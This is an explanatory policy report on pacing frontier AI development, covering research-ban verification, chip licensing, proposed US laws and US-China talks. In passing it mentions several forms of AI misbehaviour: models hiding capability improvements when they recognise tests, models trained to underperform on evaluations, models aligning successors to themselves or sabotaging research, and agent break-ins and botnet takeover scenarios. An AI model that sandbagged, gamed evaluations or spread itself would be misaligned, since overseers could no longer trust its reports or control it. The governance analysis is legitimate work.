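The draft treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms could otherwise offset its limits on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. The paper leaves the exact boundary open, but the ban would mainly cover work likely to advance frontier capabilities. It might also cover the design of better AI chips, and methods of training one model across many scattered sites, since those methods would make monitoring large sites less useful. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models.

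Algorithms are much harder to monitor than large training runs. A frontier run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, while a new algorithm may be a few lines of code that a researcher can memorise and take elsewhere. Researchers have to test their ideas, but often need very little hardware to do so. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s draw some 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty would let people keep the equivalent of 16 H100s unmonitored.

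Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, however, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory that discovered a promising method would need far more chips to confirm that the method works and to train a frontier model with it. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody knew before the ban. The review wouldn't expose the laboratory, but it would make the laboratory's discoveries hard to use in the world's largest data centres. A government with a large hidden data centre could avoid the review, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

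Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most promising for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers or search premises at short notice.

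Laboratories that declare themselves would face closer monitoring. Scher favours automated tools that check their code and screen what people ask AI models to do. Full-time auditors could work inside the companies, as embedded evaluators do now, but with a duty to report breaches of the treaty. Auditors would have reason to investigate if a model suddenly improved without an obvious cause, though models that recognise when they are being tested could hide the improvement. Some of the other ideas are weak. For example, requiring five employees to sign a statement that nobody is breaking the rules would be easy, but it wouldn't stop a competent government from cheating.

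Perhaps tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor the most important of them. Scher guesses that the threat of prison would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative.

AI systems that can do AI research themselves would undermine many of these checks. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and few people would know enough to report it. Governments could at least monitor AI systems on declared chips more intrusively than they could monitor people, because this raises fewer legal and moral objections. Scher is unsure how well countries could verify a research ban.

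### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector with enough access to detect violations can usually also steal sensitive information. A laboratory's machines hold model weights, training methods and customers' data, and a government's machines may hold military work. A complete map of data centres would also help anyone planning to bomb them. Under a ban on research, an inspector who reads a laboratory's code may learn the algorithms that the ban is supposed to keep from spreading.

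Most proposed remedies are meant to let an inspector check compliance without seeing the underlying evidence. A timed signal can show that a chip is in a region without revealing which building it is in. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks a rule. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the owner can't see or alter, could certify that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. The two sides could also rerun samples of a training run on a neutral cluster that both had helped to build.

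Each remedy depends on something that may itself be untrustworthy. An AI reviewer might miss a violation, and a company could try to deceive it or show it only some of the code. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's trusted execution environment, in one case by manipulating the processor's voltage. According to Ansari, no such environment yet covers the thousands of chips in a frontier training run. The neutral cluster would need chips that neither side had secretly modified.

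As a cruder fallback, the draft treaty requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity no method can verify with enough assurance, and inspectors check that the chips stay off. Inspecting idle chips reveals very few secrets, but their owners would lose the permitted services the chips could run, so this would be expensive to use widely.

### The risks of a remote off-switch

Offline licensing lets whoever issues the licences disable other people's chips, a power that would also be valuable to a hostile government, a criminal or a corrupt official. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue licences to forbidden projects, and blocking legitimate renewals could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the affected chips.

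Most serious proposals make a chip stop unless it has a valid licence. If chips instead ran until they received an order to stop, an owner could block the order by unplugging the network cable. But requiring a licence will sometimes cause accidental shutdowns that the other design would avoid, because a lawful user's licence can be lost or blocked.

Owners also possess the chips, so they can attack them physically. A company might look for flaws in the licensing software. A better-equipped group could disturb the voltage when the chip checks its licence, or work out the secret key from tiny changes in power use. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per security block leave enough room for defences against such attacks. A government laboratory could use an ion beam to cut new connections into a chip, but only one chip at a time, which is impractical for thousands. A hidden flaw added during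 design or manufacture would be a much greater danger because every copy of the chip would have it.

For these reasons, Ansari argues that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs a company more than complying and a government's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors. Open-source designs for the security processor would let every country look for hidden flaws. To prevent one country from controlling the switch, a licence could require signatures from several governments. If all of them had to sign, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing or failing to respond. A majority rule would avoid that, but it might allow the other governments to disable the chips of a country in the minority.

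American legislators have so far kept location checks separate from off-switches. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster planned a bill in 2025 that would have prevented unlicensed chips from starting. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act instead prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and deferred two other measures, slowing chips down and collecting more data from them, for later study. These limits make the bill easier for foreign customers to accept, but a smuggled chip would keep working even after a location check found it in China.

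### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies heavily on accounting to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and the agency investigates when the amounts don't match. It has no remote off-switch for reactors. This kind of accounting carries over well to AI chips, because both advanced chips and bomb material come from a small number of expensive facilities and both can be counted or measured. A chip registry with regular inspections would work in much the same way.

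Environmental sampling cannot detect AI training as it can uranium enrichment. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside a facility and analyse the dust, which can reveal enriched uranium long after the work has ended. In 2003, samples from Iran's Natanz site contained particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Ansari treats power monitoring as the equivalent for AI, but a power meter records a training run only if someone installed it before the run began. Training leaves no such residue, so if the owner has copied the weights elsewhere and erased the disks, an inspector who arrives a month later will find ordinary servers.

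## Proposals to slow the leading American developers by law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked only that the US government back international work on technology and institutions for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They argued that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together.

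A day later, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134, of which 267 were anonymous. Almost half came from Anthropic. Based on rough staff counts from LinkedIn, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The many senior signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, but xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future".

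The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they left open what would trigger a slowdown, what it would involve and who would run it. This made the letter easier to sign for people like Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has since proposed an "if-then" version, in which officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff into new applications or safety research.

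The letter called for an international effort, but the most detailed proposals since then start with American law. Auditors and prosecutors could enforce that law without most of the special hardware that a treaty between rivals would need.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps on 12 September:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
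2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that those governments comply.

Activists and researchers called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to understand the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the failures that researchers want to understand, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but it overlooks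 that Congress could have used a pause in 2023 to write the frontier safety law it still had not passed three years later.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that the matter was urgent. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

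On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. A significantly more capable new model would have to wait before helping to build the next one, and developers could not train or deploy models whose capabilities had outgrown their safety and security. Such a law would cover internal use, unlike the White House's review before release. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's conditions that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying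 with the law should not protect a company from liability.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who already had. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic gave up a firmer promise in February because its competitors had not matched it, so there is reason to doubt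 that it would keep these steps under strong competition.

### Four designs for a domestic law

Soon after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published a more detailed plan called *How to pace the US frontier*. It contains four options. The group would begin with a temporary halt, then move to a rule about either compute or the age of models, and adopt a ceiling on risk once competent assessors exist.

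| Rule | What auditors check | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | That all compute in use serves outside customers | Frontier training stops, but human engineers can still make existing models cheaper to run |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Where the compute goes, and whether the company has published its safety work | Most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak |
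| AI research only with models at least nine months old | Which models staff use, and whether the work counts as AI research | Less slowing than the compute rule at first, more as models get stronger |
| A maximum level of assessed risk | The company's whole operation, including its plans for emergencies | Slows development when assessors judge it dangerous |

The halt is the easiest option to set up. Developers could run their existing models for paying customers, but they would have to leave any other compute idle. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the halt, then train on it as soon as the halt ended. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the halt as a stopgap.

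The compute rule would leave 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable, after the shares for customers and safety research. The group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities about as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is 10%. For a developer that had been using half its compute for research and training, this would be a fivefold cut. In the simple model Cotra used, where labour and experiments matter equally, progress would slow by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) if humans did all the research. It would slow by a factor of five if AI systems did it, since their labour also requires compute.

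A company could get around the rule by having an outside firm, nominally an ordinary customer, use its models to produce training data and send the results back. It could also train on records of what its real customers did. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both practices, as well as buying AI-generated data from anyone else. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule, but would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

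Auditors would find it much harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects contain some of both. The group proposes making companies publish the safety work, so that a company that used the 25% to improve its models would be paying for research its competitors could also use. But publication could make the safety work less useful, since researchers would avoid testing ideas on the company's real code if they had to reveal it. The group suggests starting at 5%, allowing redactions that auditors approve, and raising the share only if the research turns out to be mostly about safety. Companies could also donate compute to safety nonprofits.

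Regulators would need to test models' capabilities to know whether the shares were slowing progress enough. A developer might train a model to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which would tend to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of the deception.

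### Making new models wait

The nine-month rule and Amodei's waiting period would both delay the use of a model to help build a better one. Each round of self-improvement would therefore take at least as long as the delay, even if the research itself took only a day.

| Waiting period | Proposed or adopted by | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 26 |
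| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, as a law | 4 to 6 |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project, as a law | 1.3 |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so a 14-day wait would probably change little at the present pace, especially since older models can still be used in the meantime. It would matter more if new models arrived every few days. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond projected from release dates that a new frontier model would arrive roughly every day by January 2027, though he questioned whether daily releases made sense (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research this much can accept a waiting period because it will have little effect if they are right.

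The nine-month wait would also give people time to discover that a model is misaligned before it could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would get new models before developers used them for their own research, the reverse of the usual order.

If the law exempted safety work, testing and monitoring, companies would have an incentive to describe capabilities research as one of those activities. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if auditors could not police them, or allow safety research only on the compute set aside for published work. The law would also have to define how much retraining turns an old model into a new one. Otherwise a company could keep improving a model that still counted as nine months old.

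### The arithmetic of a risk ceiling

Age and compute are only rough measures of danger. Under the fourth option, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

This option would reward precautions that the others ignore. A developer could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a model it caught trying to align its successor to itself, by using a safer method that was ten times less efficient, or by giving a named person the authority to shut down internal models. If assessors found the safeguards convincing, the developer could move faster. Mowshowitz finds this the most interesting of the four options but accepts that it is harder to implement.

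In one example, the AI Futures Project assumes that progress at full speed would take 18 months between two of its milestones: AI that can fully automate coding, and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It also assumes three frontier companies and a 75% chance of takeover without the ceiling. Under these assumptions, the ceiling would reduce the chance to about 40%.

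Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the total is:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

The 42% total is close to the group's target of about 40%. A 75% total without the ceiling implies an average risk of about 2.5% per company-month, so the rule would have to remove about three-fifths of that risk.

The calculation uses the length of the period at full speed, but the law is meant to lengthen that period. If the slowdown added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and 1% in each would add up to about 60%. Staying at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6%. Two more companies at the frontier would have the same effect as the extra year. A monthly limit on each company therefore does not limit the total. A law could instead set a total and divide it among the companies, reducing each one's share as the period grew longer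 or new competitors arrived.

The total risk also depends on whether the companies' failures are independent, since companies that use similar methods may share the same flaw. In the extreme case where all three could only fail together, a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 17% over 18 months. The real figure could be anywhere between that and the figure for fully independent failures. The danger would probably rise as models improved, so the AI Futures Project would allow a monthly maximum above the 1% average.

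The group acknowledges that 1% is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration permits a catastrophic failure in an aircraft about once in a billion flight-hours. Spread over the 730 hours of a month, a 1% risk is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. An AI accident could also destroy humanity's future. The group defends the 1% figure only as an improvement on the risk it expects without a law. Even 1% might be hard to reach while AI is changing so quickly.

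### Can anyone measure the risk?

There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate the next month's risk, so the assessors would have to use judgement, and experts differ widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the dispute as between people who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and people who put it above 90%. METR's risk report on several developers, one of the most thorough so far, contains no numerical estimate.

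When assessors disagree this widely, the choice of assessors could decide whether a company passes. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another puts it at 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.6%, which exceeds a 1% limit. If the lower estimate counts three times as much as the higher one, the average is 0.9%, and the company passes without having changed anything. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that withstands this pressure.

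A government could also abuse the weights to punish a company it disliked, and the June order against Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. Compute shares are harder to abuse this way because the same percentage applies to every frontier company, and an official who ignores cheating leaves clearer evidence of corruption. This supports the group's plan to start with rules that auditors can check by counting. Risk assessments might still be useful alongside these rules, for example to show which safeguards assessors from opposing camps agree are missing.

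### Would China catch up?

President Trump objects mainly that slowing down would help China. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that the administration treats AI leadership as a geopolitical contest and that Congress is too divided to act.

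The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American ones, because they distil American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That implies Chinese progress would fall to between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed. Scher and colleagues had estimated that catching up would take only six months.

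Suppose the American lead is six months and half of China's progress depends on America's. If American developers stop, China advances at half speed and catches up after 12 months. If they slow to half speed instead, China advances at three-quarters of its normal speed and catches up after 24 months, by which time the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress. Either way, the delay is a year, which matches the group's own conclusion that a slowdown in the United States alone can delay progress by about a year at most.

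If so, it matters when the United States uses that year. The AI Futures Project would prefer to use most of it late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can do more of the safety research. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate coding, but its members disagree about whether to start now. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting is risky because officials may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has already passed it. As a first step, the group recommends a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research.

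How much China depends on American work is very uncertain. *America First*, by mtslive, cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech to support the view that slowing American progress would also slow open models elsewhere. But it describes the Chinese teams as extremely talented and only months behind with less compute. If most of their progress is their own, an American slowdown would delay frontier AI by little more than the present lead.

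The effect also depends on whether a law slows American research or the release of American models, because Chinese developers can distil only models they can use. The compute rule would push companies to serve more outside customers, and the nine-month rule would put models on sale before their developers could use them for research. Both could slow American research while still giving Chinese developers many opportunities for distillation. A law meant to preserve the American lead would therefore need to include strong defences against distillation.

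The risk of theft is a stronger argument for slowing down. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a capable foreign government, so if they race to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost at once. If the companies spent the extra time on security, they could end up further ahead than if they had raced. Anthropic says its recent delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

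Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside a slowdown, to keep the chip advantage that allows American developers to be cautious. The AI Futures Project says Washington could end the slowdown if China came close to overtaking. That option is useful only if officials notice China catching up in time, and it might leave both countries racing with more dangerous models than they have today.

### What legal power would Washington use?

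Although it accepts that some measures may need Congress, the AI Futures Project believes the government could require a slowdown now with little preparation. A reader commenting on the group's plan disputes this, because agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and no existing statute mentions compute shares, frontier training runs or limits on capability.

According to the reader, two emergency laws remain. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict foreign economic transactions, but in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Court treated the lack of any earlier tariff under the act as evidence against the president's reading, and no president has used the act to slow a technology either. The Defense Production Act lets the government allocate scarce resources for national defence.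 That power fits a rule about compute better than one about the age of models, but courts might still doubt that Congress meant the act to restrain an industry.

Hammond instead proposes an industry consortium under section 708 of the same act, which provides an antitrust defence. Without that defence, a joint pause might be illegal, as Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The consortium would fund independent evaluators, monitor internal use and run a procedure for coordinated delays. It would need the support of both the companies and the president, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that he would be harder to persuade than the companies.

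### Lost benefits and suspicious motives

Slowing AI could delay cures as well as dangers. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. But extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who expects a much smaller reduction, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang presumably does since he calls the risks overblown, has good reason to oppose the delay.

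Most of the proposals would also leave present models available. The compute rule would probably make them cheaper, since developers would have to devote 70% of their capacity to customers. Ball says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, and that progress would still be much faster than it is today.

Other critics suspect that the companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks has complained that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026). Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation on X, and has since proposed rules that would spare smaller competitors by applying only to companies at or near the frontier. But the compute rule could burden a new frontier developer with few customers, which would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Exempting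 such developers would remove that advantage for incumbents but would let newcomers race to develop frontier AI.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The companies' conduct doesn't settle what their motives are. Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying a model at least six weeks just after its shares began trading, but it adopted a much shorter waiting period than the one Amodei wants the law to impose.

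### Critics who want a halt now

Some critics consider all of this too weak. Soares called the employees' letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought many people would not have signed a letter that included it.

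In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause immediately, and quoted their companies' promises. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt development if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" level before strong safeguards were in place. Shortly before Sanders wrote, OpenAI had labeled its Astra model "critical". It restricted access and took extra precautions, but Altman still planned to release the model soon. According to Kahn, the training pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks.

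The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further and argued that nobody at a frontier company should be working on capabilities. He does not think the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because if the next model is dangerous enough, a company is better off stopping even if its rivals continue, and its example makes it easier for them to stop too. On his view, a company that waits for Congress to bind its competitors is taking a risk that is not even in its own interest. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

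## Talks between the United States and China

An agreement that bound both countries would answer Trump's objection that slowing American developers helps China. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but they did not agree on any limits to its development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting.

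The Lima understanding was easy to accept because no leader wants to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. It doesn't mention the AI systems that might interpret radar and satellite data. A false warning from one of these systems could strongly influence a president who has only minutes to decide.

Trump and Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Just before the leaders met in Washington that week, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

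The Washington summit nevertheless produced the first written commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House's text beside a Chinese version, and the two are almost identical. The Chinese text still calls the technology AI, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries would call it "super intelligence".

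The written record of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is thinner. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not say that Trump accepted this proposal.

| Meeting | In writing | Reported by American officials only |
|---|---|---|
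| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both sides will say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of AI | Agreement on "minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions |

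The "minimum guardrails" remain undefined. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could reject global regulation and still want a private understanding with China.

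### What did the leaders agree about military AI?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the claim about military decisions on television after returning from Shenzhen. Neither government has published a text, and Xinhua did not mention military decisions in its account of the meeting. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

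Bessent also described the agreement's scope in different ways, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later in the interview he spoke only of launching a major operation.

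The broad version would go beyond existing American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every strike, so a missile defence system that fires by itself can comply. Under the narrow version, a general could order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines. Until the two governments publish something, it is safest to treat the claim as an American official's summary of a conversation.

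### What China wants

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its binding rules mainly concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

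This gives Chinese officials a form of review before release, which is only voluntary in the United States. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could use a powerful model for its own research without this review, much as an American one could.

Chinese guidance on frontier risks is less strict. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but is not binding.

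Abroad, Beijing presents itself as the defender of countries that might be shut out of AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for human control and for an equal right to develop the technology. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which plainly include American chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

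Chinese officials have also called for restraint more directly. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes, and warned against disorderly competition between countries. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris a month later that relations between the two countries were getting worse just as the science required cooperation.

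These statements show what Beijing is willing to say in public, but it gives up little by making them. China is behind at the frontier, so it would benefit if American development slowed. Its government has also pushed for faster adoption of AI across the economy, with a target of 70% adoption for new smart devices and agents by 2027.

### What the United States wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race". In it, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and accuses some of them of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. Two months later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of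 AI".

Bessent argues for talking to China without slowing down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before Shenzhen he told a New York audience that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

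In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht offers a more general explanation of American reluctance. He argues that Washington needs little from other countries because it could regulate most of the frontier through its own laws. It might want bases, intelligence or trade concessions from them, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI.

That argument is convincing for most countries but less so for China. American law can stop OpenAI from training a model, but OpenAI would have no assurance that DeepSeek would stop too. Chinese restraint would therefore have some value to any administration that wanted a slowdown, though the present one does not want one.

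### Is the lead decisive?

Many American officials think that winning the AI race matters a great deal, which makes an agreement on limits harder to reach. If the first country to build superintelligence could disable its rival's weapons or grow its own economy many times faster, even a lead of a few months would be worth protecting, and the country behind would have just as much reason to refuse a freeze that kept it behind.

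This argument holds only if the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, being ahead only determines which country loses control first. Two governments that believe equally strongly in superintelligence could therefore still disagree about racing if one is more confident than the other that it can control the technology.

China's emphasis on adoption suggests that its leaders may care less about superintelligence than Washington does. If so, Beijing might lose little by accepting a limit on the most advanced models. But leaders who don't expect superintelligence soon would also see little reason to accept inspectors to prevent it.

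### How near is the danger?

Leicht considers such differences in belief a major obstacle in their own right. One example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers of access to American chips. India or the European Union would have bargained hard over their tiers if they had understood how much AI compute might matter, but most governments barely reacted. Leicht thinks governments will keep changing their minds as AI improves, and each change could reopen a compromise that took years to reach.

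Americans also disagree among themselves, with Amodei issuing warnings and Trump talking of a hoax. Chinese negotiators cannot easily tell which view will shape American policy in two years.

An if-then agreement, like the one the Institute for Progress proposed for automated AI research, could solve part of this problem. A government that thinks the danger is decades away would expect to give up very little in the meantime. But it would immediately have to accept whatever testing and inspection the condition required.

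### Secrecy around military AI

Military systems would be even harder to inspect than civilian training runs. Neither country will let the other examine the software that selects its targets, and an inspection would not cover any version installed afterward.

A rule that nobody can check may still hold if both sides want to follow it anyway, as with the Lima understanding. Autonomous drones are different, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can choose its own target keeps working. A military that keeps a human in control may therefore lose some of its drones' usefulness, and it would have to trust an enemy to accept the same loss.

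### Broken promises

In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. By 2018 a senior NSA official was saying China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denies such accusations and has grievances of its own. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and the United States tightened its chip rules again just before the Shenzhen summit.

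AI has added to the disputes between the two countries. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a hacking campaign. American developers also accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

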